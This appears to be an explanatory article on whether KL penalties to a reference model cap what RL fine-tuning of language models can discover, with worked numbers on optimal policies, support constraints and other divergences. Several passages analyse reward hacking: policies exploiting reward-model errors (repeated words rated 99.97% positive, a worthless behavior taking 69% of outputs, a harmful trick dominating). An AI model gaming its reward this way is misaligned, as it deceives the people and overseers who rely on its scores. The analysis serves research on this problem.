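# Whether divergence penalties to a base model cap what fine-tuning can discover

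## What the penalty is and what counts as a discovery

Given a prompt, a large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over complete responses. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and reward, a policy is anything that assigns probabilities to possible actions. Here the model is a policy whose actions are complete responses.

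Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous body of text, which yields a base model, and then often fine-tune it by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model being trained (the policy) generates several responses to a prompt, called rollouts. A scoring procedure rates them, and an update to the network's weights makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the model generates these responses itself, training can reinforce a strategy that appears in no human demonstration. This is the appeal of RL over imitation, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training. In many runs, though, developers subtract from the score a penalty for diverging from the model they started with. Researchers disagree about whether this penalty stops training from discovering new behavior, useful or harmful, partly because they mean different things by "new".

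### Where the rewards and the penalty come from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second network, the reward model, which predicts human judgments. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed paid labelers four continuations of a passage from a book and asked them to pick the happiest. They fitted a reward model to about 5,000 of these choices, then used it to score two million responses while training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. This was about 400 scored responses for every human choice, so GPT-2's training depended heavily on the reward model's predictions.

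Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, replaces the reward model with a program. A response gets a fixed reward if the program can confirm that the answer is right, and no reward otherwise. This works for mathematics and for instructions whose outcome can be checked.

The penalty is older than either name. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a network to write melodies with rules of music theory as the reward; since such rules capture a good melody only partly, they kept a frozen copy of the network as it stood after learning from data, and charged the policy for diverging from the copy. Ziegler and colleagues carried the device over to large pretrained language models. Their modified reward for a response y to a prompt x is

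R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π is the policy, ρ is the frozen reference model and β sets the price of drift.

Ziegler and colleagues added the penalty for several reasons. It keeps the outputs varied. It also keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are meaningful, which is a concern about the reliability of the reward, not about discovery. In the storytelling tasks, the penalty was also part of how the task was defined, because labelers judged only style and coherence had to come from the reference model. When the researchers used an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward and left out the penalty, the policy produced strings of repeated words that the classifier rated 99.97% positive.

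The reference model need not be the base model. In the storytelling tasks, it was GPT-2 after further training on books. Lambert's chapter *Regularization*, in a textbook on RLHF, says it is most often a model already tuned to follow instructions. The chapter lists the penalty as standard in most RLHF code as of 2026, while Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* says that many RLVR recipes have dropped it.

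### How the penalty measures drift

The average of log [π/ρ] over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and after some training the policy gives them 0.5 each. For A the log ratio is ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.588, which slightly raises the reward. For B it is ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.609, which lowers it. The policy produces each half the time, so the divergence is 0.5 × (−0.588) + 0.5 × 1.609 = 0.511 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. At β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the average reward by 0.051.

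This is the reverse KL because it averages over the policy's responses. The forward KL averages over the reference model's responses and inverts the ratio, which gives 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368. The gap between the two is small in this example but becomes very large when one of the probabilities is very small.

| Reference (A, B) | Policy (A, B) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
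| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 0 | 0.11 | infinite |
| 0.999999, 0.000001 | 0.5, 0.5 | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | infinite | 0.69 |

Reverse KL barely increases when the policy stops giving a response altogether, but it increases a lot when the policy starts giving one that the reference model would almost never give. Forward KL does the opposite. The usual penalty is reverse KL, partly because it is easy to estimate. Lambert explains that an estimate needs only samples from the policy, which training produces anyway, and their log-probabilities under the two models. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, amounts to minimizing a forward KL from the examples to the model.

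In the third row, B's probability rises from one in a million to one in two, yet the divergence is only about 6 nats because it depends on the logarithm of that half-million-fold increase. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training so that their policies would end up 6 nats from the reference model on one storytelling task and 10 on the other.

Those figures are for whole responses. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its log ratio is a sum over tokens, and the penalty can be stated per token or per response. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, says that proximal policy optimization (PPO) applies the penalty at each token, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, applies it at the level of the prompt. For readers of the literature, knowing whether a figure is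 per token or per response matters more than knowing where the algorithm applies the penalty. A drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 6 nats over a response of 600 tokens. The average also doesn't show where the drift occurs. The policy could match the reference model on 599 tokens, with all 6 nats coming from the one token that commits the response to an unusual approach.

PPO also contains a restraint, called clipping, that people sometimes mistake for the penalty. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) compare the policy's probability for each sampled action (in a language model, a token) with its probability under the policy that generated the current batch. Their objective gives no further credit for pushing that ratio outside a band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. After each round of updates, the new policy becomes the point of comparison, so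 clipping doesn't limit how far the model can move from its starting point over many rounds. A token whose probability grows by the full 20% every round goes from one in a million to one in two in 72 rounds, provided that it appears in the samples and earns a reward. Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, but they too measured it from the previous policy, so "KL penalty" in a paper on PPO may mean a much looser constraint than a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

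Some training recipes keep the penalty but occasionally replace the reference model with the latest policy. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyze these resets in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They too separate the reference model's role as an anchor from its use in probability ratios.

### Support, and a constraint built on it

A divergence penalty lowers a model's training score as the model drifts from the base model. A different rule could forbid certain outputs and leave the rest alone. Describing such a rule requires the concept of support, the set of outputs to which a model gives a probability above zero.

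Support in the literal sense, meaning every output with nonzero probability, is useless for language models. The softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, never returns exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that every finite response the generation rules allow therefore has positive probability, and that many correct ones are so improbable that nobody will ever see them. Li and Liu (2026) draw the same conclusion in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* and ask what a model can produce within finite budgets for sampling and training. The practical substitute is effective support, meaning the outputs whose probability exceeds a stated threshold or that turn up in a stated number of samples.

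Whether a behavior counts as a discovery depends on the combined probability of all responses that display it, because even an ordinary response can be very improbable on its own. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability below one in a billion. Wu and colleagues add up the probability of every correct response to a question and check whether the total passes the threshold.

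The standard measurement is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single sample succeeds with probability s, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − s)^k. A model with s = 1% has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of 63%. Failing to find a correct answer is weaker evidence than it looks. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 samples without a success, the 95% upper bound on s is still about 1 in 2,700. Such a test could easily miss a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 samples, which a training run with millions of rollouts could readily find.

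A support constraint is a rule based on the threshold. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) states one for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed record of past actions and cannot try new ones. In each state, the new policy must give zero probability to any action that had a probability of ε or less under the policy that produced the record. It may choose the probabilities of the other actions freely.

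Neither the support constraint nor the KL penalty is stricter in every case, as the earlier example of responses A and B shows when ε is 0.01. If the reference model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, the support constraint lets the policy put all its probability on B, which gives a reverse KL of 2.3 nats. If the reference model gives B a probability of one in a million, the support constraint rules B out, however good it is, while the KL penalty allows B but penalizes it.

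### Three senses of "new"

In the most literal sense, a behavior is new if the base model gives it probability zero. The softmax makes this nearly impossible for the raw model, but common sampling settings make it possible. Many developers sample only from the most likely tokens, such as those that together make up 95% of the probability, so a token that the raw model would choose 2% of the time can have a probability of exactly zero in practice.

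In a looser sense, a behavior is new if it is so rare that no feasible number of samples would show it. A one-in-a-billion behavior has about a 0.2% chance of appearing even once in two million rollouts. Huang and colleagues note that with a right-or-wrong reward, a batch without any correct response gives no learning signal. But the rollouts come from the current policy, whose probabilities change during training. If a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right one time in ten, it will complete all ten one time in ten billion. If something rewards the early steps separately, training can raise their probabilities first, and the complete solution may then become likely enough to appear in samples. Li and Liu describe behaviors of this kind as lying behind barriers, and argue that crossing them takes help such as search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps.

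The remaining sense concerns the content of a behavior, which is new if it combines familiar steps in an unfamiliar way. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, study Countdown, a puzzle in which the player builds an arithmetic expression from given numbers to hit a target. They represent each solution as a tree of smaller calculations and find that RL generalizes to tree shapes absent from training. A shape absent from the training problems may still appear in the base model's output, though, and papers on composition do not always check both. Whether a behavior is new in this sense also depends on how finely its steps are divided. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematical tests, distinguishes combining known skills from adopting a qualitatively new strategy, but if each token counts as a step, any strategy written in ordinary words is a combination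 of familiar steps.

A behavior can be new in one sense and old in another. A particular random 20-digit number contains only familiar digits and has a positive probability, yet no one will sample it. The base model might produce a Countdown solution with an unfamiliar shape once in fifty attempts. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a less clear-cut case, in which a model had all the separate skills for a chain of algebra problems, but RL improved its work on chains only when earlier supervised training had included a few short ones.

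These definitions don't depend on whether a response is good or bad. KL divergence and support compare probabilities, and a harmful response can be as close to the reference model as a helpful one. Ziegler and colleagues learned this from a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so that training favored text labelers disliked while still keeping the policy close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt.

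People give three main answers to what limits discovery, and each may hold for different training runs. The first is that the penalty sets the limit. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that when the reference model is imperfect, a KL penalty on the whole policy, forward or reverse, leaves the best policy short of full correctness. The second is that the limit is whatever the model can sample. This fits the runs in *What Broke & Why*, where RL raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three. The third is that there is no fixed limit, because learned skills can combine into further ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems scored 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% for the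 same model after ordinary RL.

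## What each constraint permits, worked out with numbers

The rewards, β and the reference model's probabilities determine the best policy under a KL penalty, so it can be calculated without training. The calculation shows how common a rare behavior would become if training worked perfectly. A modest KL penalty can allow extremely rare behaviors to become common if they earn more reward than the alternatives, though finding them during training is usually the harder part.

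### The best policy under a KL penalty

Fix a prompt, and write π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability of a response y. The task is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another can't raise this total. So every response must have the same marginal value, which is r(y) − β ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β. Setting that equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

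π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has this derivation in a few lines.

Dymetman (2026) derives π* differently in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, by showing that the objective for any policy π equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the single best policy. A real network can't represent every distribution, so its best policy is the one it can represent with the smallest reverse KL from π*. The formula for π* is much older than language models. In physics it is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution (*Exponential families from a single KL identity*, 2026).

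In the earlier example, the reference model gives responses A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If B earns a reward of 1 and A earns nothing, then at β = 0.5 the formula multiplies B's weight by e², or about 7.39, and B's probability rises to 0.45. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and B's probability rises to 0.9996. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. β therefore indicates very little about how strongly the penalty constrains the model unless the scale of the rewards is also given.

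Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and π* is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the best policy is exactly the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. Lowering β to 0.1 has the same effect as conditioning on ten independent judgments that the text is inoffensive.

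Korbak and colleagues use this reading to separate choosing a target distribution from getting a model to match it. The penalty is part of choosing the target, because it helps define π*, while difficulty in sampling is part of matching it. The formula also doesn't describe the path training takes, and they concede that their account doesn't explain why reward in earlier RLHF runs rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

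If π_ref(y) is zero, then π*(y) is zero however large the reward, just as a prior of zero stays zero under Bayes' rule. Any policy that gave y some probability would have an infinite KL divergence from π_ref. This caps what fine-tuning can discover, but the cap has almost no effect on a softmax model, which gives every output some probability. A penalized policy also never completely loses a bad behavior that the base model has.

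### The price of a rare behavior

Let p be the total reference probability of all responses that display some behavior. A policy can make the behavior certain by giving every other response zero probability and multiplying the probabilities of the remaining ones by 1/p. Each remaining response then has a log ratio of ln(1/p), so the policy's KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/p) nats. Dymetman proves that every other policy that always displays the behavior has a larger KL divergence.

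Making a model always give one particular response can take much more KL divergence from the reference model than making it always display a behavior. If a tenth of the reference model's responses display the behavior, making it certain takes 2.3 nats. Always giving one particular 200-token response, where the reference model assigns each token a probability of 0.9, takes 21 nats, even if that response displays the same behavior.

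Now suppose that the behavior earns Δ more than anything else the model might do. The formula for π* gives its final odds:

π*(behavior) / π*(everything else) = p/(1 − p) · exp(Δ/β)

The behavior appears in half of responses when its reward advantage Δ equals β ln[(1 − p)/p], where p is its probability under the base model. For small p, this is about β ln(1/p).

A behavior with a base probability of p = 10⁻⁹, one response in a billion, requires a divergence of ln(10⁹) = 20.7 nats to become certain. If its advantage is 1, then β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 22,000. This raises its probability only to about 0.00002, so few users would ever see it. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is e²⁰, about 485 million, and the probability rises to 0.33. At β = 0.01, the probability is within 10⁻³⁴ of 1.

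Lowering β from 0.06 to 0.04 would raise the behavior's frequency from 2% of responses to 99%. For a behavior this rare, there is only a narrow range of β between mostly suppressing it and mostly allowing it. That range shifts slowly as the behavior gets rarer. Dymetman calculates that making 90% of responses correct takes β = 0.23 when the base model is right one time in ten. The same formula gives β = 0.044 when the base model is right one time in a billion, so a success rate a hundred million times lower requires a β only about five times smaller.

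*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* uses the same odds formula to prove that a KL penalty with any β above zero leaves the best policy short of full correctness. But the shortfall can be too small to matter, as it is at 10⁻³⁴. With a base model that is right half the time and β = 0.1, it is about 1 in 22,000. The theorem matters in practice mainly when β is large relative to the reward.

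All of this depends on the advantage Δ, which a correct answer doesn't always have. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that low β combined with equal rewards for all correct answers tends to produce a best policy concentrated on one kind of answer. This happens because the formula gives two responses with the same reward the same multiplier, so they keep their relative probabilities.

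Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a familiar method in one response in ten and by an unfamiliar method in one response in a billion, and the checker gives either a reward of 1. The familiar method stays a hundred million times as common at every β. As β approaches zero, almost all responses use the familiar method, and the unfamiliar one's share approaches 10⁻⁸. Lowering the penalty doesn't help, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out. They propose raising the reward of good but improbable responses. By the odds formula, at β = 0.05 the unfamiliar method would need a bonus of 0.05 × ln(10⁸) = 0.92 to become as common as the familiar one.

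So the favorable arithmetic applies to problems where the familiar methods fail, or to rewards that distinguish a better answer from an acceptable one. It also applies to a harmful trick, which stays rare under the best policy if it scores no better than honest work but can become dominant if it scores where honest work fails.

A network's limits can also prevent it from reaching π*. Dymetman built a toy case with 27 possible sequences of three tokens, nine of them correct because their first and last tokens match. The base model was right about 35% of the time. The policy was too simple to make its last token depend on its first, so it couldn't represent the ideal distribution, which covers all nine correct sequences. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. Real networks are far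 more flexible, but the example suggests that a small β can remove variety the formula would have kept.

### What it costs to find the behavior

The calculation so far assumes that training somehow learns of the behavior's reward, which in practice means sampling the behavior first.

| Reference probability p | Price of certainty (nats) | β giving even odds, for an advantage of 1 | Average samples to see it once |
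|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.6 | 0.22 | 100 |
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 0.14 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.072 | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 20.7 | 0.048 | 1 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 0.036 | 1 trillion |

Making a behavior a thousand times rarer in the base model adds 6.9 nats to the divergence needed to produce it, because that divergence grows with the logarithm of rarity. The number of samples needed to find the behavior grows in proportion to rarity, so it rises a thousandfold. A billion samples give a 63% chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion behavior at least once, and a 95% chance takes about three billion.

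At β = 0.01, the formula predicts that the one-in-a-billion behavior will take over, but a run of two million rollouts will almost certainly never produce it. Removing the penalty from that run wouldn't help. The penalty becomes the limit when it is heavier and the behavior is more common. A behavior that appears once in a hundred responses turns up in any sizable batch, but at β = 0.5 and an advantage of 1, the penalty holds it to 7% of the best policy's responses.

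The figure of one billion applies to blind sampling from an unchanging model. Rewards for partial progress can reduce it, and so can learning that generalizes from sampled responses to ones the model has never produced. The extent of this generalization has to be measured experimentally because it can't be derived from the closed-form optimum.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, with no training. Many papers give the KL divergence of the resulting policy from the reference model as ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, the reference model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other, so the divergence can never exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula grows without limit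 as n increases. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to repeat one, which is generally true of long text.

Where the formula is accurate, it converts a divergence in nats into a number of draws. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats on one storytelling task, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,100 responses. Their other figure, 10 nats, corresponds to the best of about 60,000. The best of a billion draws displays the one-in-a-billion behavior 63% of the time, and the bound on the divergence is 19.7 nats. The true divergence is about 12.4 nats if the reward distinguishes only between responses that display the behavior and those that don't. That is a small divergence for a policy, but reaching it this way takes a billion draws.

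Repetition can reduce the computation the search needs. *BOND* (2024) describes training a policy to imitate its own best-of-n choices, then drawing the next choices from the improved policy. With n as small as 2 or 4, reward kept rising after versions that imitated a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 had leveled off. At the same distance from the reference model, the repeated and fixed versions had about the same quality.

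If the imitation were perfect, thirty rounds of best-of-2 would be equivalent to taking the best of 2³⁰ draws, a little over a billion. Each round doubles the number of draws, because the better of two responses that are each the better of two is the best of four. This works only if the paired responses differ in reward along the way. If only the one-in-a-billion response earns any reward, the early comparisons are all ties and the policy has no better response to imitate.

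### Two behaviors that a support constraint treats differently

When applied to a language model, the support constraint of Kumar and colleagues works token by token. With a threshold of 0.01, it bars any token that the reference model gives a probability of 1% or less at that point in the response.

A behavior that consists of thirty tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 given those before it, has a total probability of 0.5³⁰, or 0.93 in a billion. Another behavior is almost equally rare because it depends on a single token with a probability of one in a billion, after which the rest of the response is nearly certain to follow.

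The token threshold allows the thirty-token behavior without penalty, because the reference model gives each token a probability of one half. It rules out the single-token behavior no matter how large the reward. A KL penalty treats the two almost identically, at 20.8 nats for the thirty-token behavior and 20.7 for the single-token behavior. If the penalty is spread over the tokens, as in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), then at β = 0.05 the thirty-token behavior would incur thirty penalties of 0.035 and the single-token behavior one penalty of 1.04, so the totals are nearly equal.

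Both behaviors take about a billion samples to find, so although the support constraint permits the thirty-token behavior, it doesn't help the model discover it. The constraint determines whether the policy may adopt a behavior once it has been found. A token threshold would stop a behavior, good or bad, that depends on one very unlikely step, but not one built from ordinary steps, however strange the whole may be. The threshold also doesn't stop a result that the model can reach through another wording with every token above 1%.

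A policy inside the threshold can also diverge far from the reference model. Choosing a token with a reference probability of just over 1% adds up to 4.6 nats, so a response of 600 such tokens could have a divergence of almost 2,800 nats. At β = 0.05, a KL penalty would subtract about 138 from the objective, far more than the reward could offset if a correct answer earns 1.

Even following the threshold strictly moves the policy somewhat away from the reference model. Suppose tokens with a probability of 1% or less together make up 3% of the probability at each step. Only about one in 440 of the reference model's 200-token responses would then avoid all such tokens, and a policy that changed only by no longer using them would diverge from the reference model by 6.1 nats over a response of that length.

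Applying the threshold to whole responses would bar almost all of them. At most 100 responses to a prompt can have a probability of 1% or more, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. If the prompt asks for an essay, there may be no such response, and then no policy could obey the rule.

Lowering the threshold can allow short answers that contain very unlikely tokens. If each token of a typical answer contributes 0.5 nats of surprise, a 500-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A threshold low enough to allow that would also allow a short answer containing ten one-in-a-billion tokens. Adding up the probabilities of all responses that display the same behavior, as Wu and colleagues do for correct answers, avoids this problem. But someone must specify beforehand which responses belong together, which is awkward for behaviors that nobody has seen yet.

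### Why the choice of divergence matters

The logarithmic penalty is specific to reverse KL, and other divergences give very different penalties. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of divergences in a common form. Each is the average, over the reference model's outputs, of a function of u, the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. The function is u ln u for reverse KL, −ln u for forward KL and (u − 1)² for the chi-squared divergence.

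If fine-tuning raises a behavior's probability from one in a billion to one half, u is half a billion for the responses that display it. Averaging over the reference model's outputs weights those responses by one in a billion. Under reverse KL, the result is about half the logarithm of u. Under chi-squared, u is squared, so the penalty is very large despite the small weight. Under forward KL, the behavior itself contributes almost nothing, and the penalty comes from halving the probability of everything else.

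| Constraint | Moving half the mass, p = 10⁻³ | Moving half the mass, p = 10⁻⁹ | Moving all of it, p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 2.8 | 9.7 | 20.7 |
| Forward KL | 0.69 | 0.69 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | 249 | 250 million | 1 billion |
| Token threshold of 0.01, every token above it | free | free | free |
| Token threshold of 0.01, one token of probability p | barred | barred | barred |

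The forward KL penalty for moving half the probability to a new behavior is about ln 2, however rare the behavior was. Repeating the marginal-value argument shows that the best policy under this penalty is π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives from this that the probability left outside the best strategy is at most β divided by that strategy's advantage. The strategy's original rarity has almost no effect on the result. With an advantage of 1 and β = 0.1, the one-in-a-billion behavior ends up with a probability of 0.9 under forward KL, compared with 0.00002 under reverse KL.

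Forward KL heavily penalizes a policy only for giving too little probability to outputs the reference model produces. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) uses it to keep training from discarding plausible tokens while leaving the policy free to explore, and reports better results than with reverse KL. The paper compares the policy to a modified copy of itself, not to a fixed reference model, so the result is only loosely relevant to the calculations here.

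Forward KL does not guarantee variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that when β is small, its best policy can be just as concentrated as reverse KL's. Like reverse KL, it also preserves the base model's relative probabilities for two equally rewarded responses, so switching to forward KL does not help an unfamiliar method that only matches a familiar one's reward.

Chi-squared is the severe case. A policy that always shows the behavior has a chi-squared divergence of about 1/p, which is also the average number of samples the base model needs to produce the behavior once. At β = 0.1 and an advantage of 1, the best policy under a chi-squared penalty would raise the behavior's frequency from one in a billion to only six in a billion. Raising it to half of all responses would take a β of about 10⁻⁹, so the penalty does cap discovery for any β that a developer would plausibly choose. Chi-squared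 is large when the policy relies on responses that the reference model rarely gives, and coverage bounds in offline reinforcement learning deal with the same problem.

Best-of-n sampling shows the same contrast. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists an upper bound of n − 1 − ln n for forward KL, while the bound for reverse KL grows only as ln n. Forward KL is so high because best-of-n almost never keeps the lowest-ranked responses. The paper's bound for a related family, the Rényi divergences, implies a chi-squared divergence from the reference model of up to about n/2, which grows linearly with the number of draws.

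### Resetting the reference model

These prices assume that the reference model stays fixed. Suppose instead that developers train until the policy reaches its optimum, make that policy the new reference model, and train again with the same reward and the same β. The first round multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), apart from the constant that keeps the total at one. The second round multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again. After m rounds,

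π_m(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(m r(y)/β)

which is the best policy for a single round with a penalty of β/m. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves this accumulation. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses the same algebra for another purpose. It takes a model trained at one β and calculates what a weaker or stronger penalty would have produced, by raising the ratio of trained to original probabilities to a power.

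For the one-in-a-billion behavior with an advantage of 1 and β = 0.1, the probability rises to 0.00002 after the first round, 0.33 after the second and 0.9999 after the third. After two resets, the penalty no longer keeps the behavior rare. With β = 1, the probability would take 21 rounds to exceed 0.5. The limit depends on both β and the number of resets, so a developer who reports only β hasn't specified it. If the reward changes between rounds, the rewards add up, so a behavior that earned a little in each of several rounds can become as common as one that earned a lot in a single round.

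Resets don't avoid the search problem. The first round has to raise the behavior from one response in a billion to one in 45,000, and a real run can't do that if it never samples the behavior. At one in 45,000, a few hundred thousand rollouts will almost certainly include it. For this reason, *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* distinguishes further rounds from further passes over the same data, since only a new round draws its samples from the improved policy. Developers who reset before training has converged will get less loosening than β/m suggests. Huang and colleagues prove that in the exact version the support stays the same in every round, so no number of resets can produce a response that started with zero probability.

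Resetting a KL penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point, but resetting a support constraint can only shrink the set of tokens the policy may produce. After one round, the policy gives the barred tokens a probability of zero. If that policy becomes the new reference model, those tokens stay barred, and any permitted token that training has pushed below the 1% threshold becomes barred too.

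## What the theory of offline reinforcement learning predicts

The calculations in the previous section took the reward as given, but in RLHF the reward is only an estimate. It is least reliable for unfamiliar responses, which are the ones that matter for discovery. Offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed record of past actions, has a well-developed theory of this problem. The theory guarantees only that a careful learner can match the best policy its data cover.

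### A reward learned from a fixed record

In the usual form of RLHF, people make their comparisons before the policy starts training, so the reward model scores the policy's new responses by extrapolating from old judgments. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) therefore treats RLHF as learning a reward from data collected in advance. If a new kind of response gets a high score, the response may be good, or the score may be wrong because the reward model had no similar examples to learn from, and more training on the same scores won't show which is true.

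Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show how choosing the action with the highest average recorded reward fails even in a very simple problem. A learner has a record of actions and their rewards, and must choose one action. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.25. Suppose the record has 990 entries for the good action and one for each of ten bad ones. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the bad actions gave 1 on its single try. If so, the learner will pick a bad action, even though 99% of its data concern the good one.

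Pessimism fixes this by ranking actions by a cautious estimate of their reward instead of their average recorded reward. Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract √(ln(2A/δ) / 2N(a)) from each average, where A is the number of actions, N(a) is the number of times action a appears in the record, and δ is a small allowed probability of error. With δ = 0.001, the lucky action, which has one entry, loses 2.24 and falls from 1 to −1.24. The good action, which has 990 entries, loses only 0.07 and falls from 0.5 to 0.43, so the learner now chooses it.

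How well this works depends on concentrability, which measures how thinly the record covers a given policy. If μ(a) is the share of the record that consists of action a, the concentrability of a policy π is the smallest number C for which π(a)/μ(a) ≤ C for every action. A policy that always takes an action found in one entry out of a hundred has C = 100. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee for a record of N entries is

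J(π) − J(π̂) ≲ √(C/N)

where J is a policy's average reward and π̂ is the policy that the pessimistic learner chooses. The comparison policy π can be any policy, optimal or not. With C = 100 and 10,000 entries, the learner falls short of π by at most about 0.1. With C equal to a billion and the same record, the formula gives 316, which is no guarantee at all if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when C is 2 or more, no algorithm can beat √(C/N) in the worst case. But when the best action makes up more than half of the record, a learner can copy the most common action, and its expected error shrinks exponentially as the record grows.

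The same contrast holds for RLHF. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that choosing the policy with the highest fitted reward can fail, while a pessimistic version is close to optimal if the data cover a good policy. When the preference data come from the reference model, as they often do, a policy that always displays a behavior the reference model shows with probability p has a concentrability of at least 1/p. The guarantee would therefore cover a one-in-a-billion behavior only after well over a billion comparisons. Finding the behavior by chance takes roughly as many samples, but here people would have to judge them.

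### Why a KL penalty is too weak a form of pessimism

A KL penalty resembles pessimism because it lowers the scores of responses that the reference model rarely gives, which have the least data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the penalty doesn't lower these scores enough. As a response's reference probability p falls, the statistical uncertainty about it grows roughly as 1/√p, whereas the KL penalty grows only as ln(1/p).

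Suppose ordinary responses are worth 0.5, and one in 10,000 of the reference model's responses shows a behavior that makes it worth 0. The reward model scores ordinary responses correctly but gives the worthless ones a 1. Its average squared error on the reference model's responses is only 0.0001, so it would look excellent in a test. At β = 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty shows the worthless behavior 69% of the time, and true average quality falls from 0.5 to 0.16.

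Chi-squared divergence, which the previous section found to be very severe on rare behaviors, fits this problem better because it measures how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. A standard inequality gives

average error under π ≤ √(C × average squared error under π_ref)

where C is now the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses instead of the maximum. This average equals one plus the chi-squared divergence as defined earlier. A policy that always displayed the worthless behavior would have C = 10,000, and the bound would be √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1, exactly the size of the reward model's mistake.

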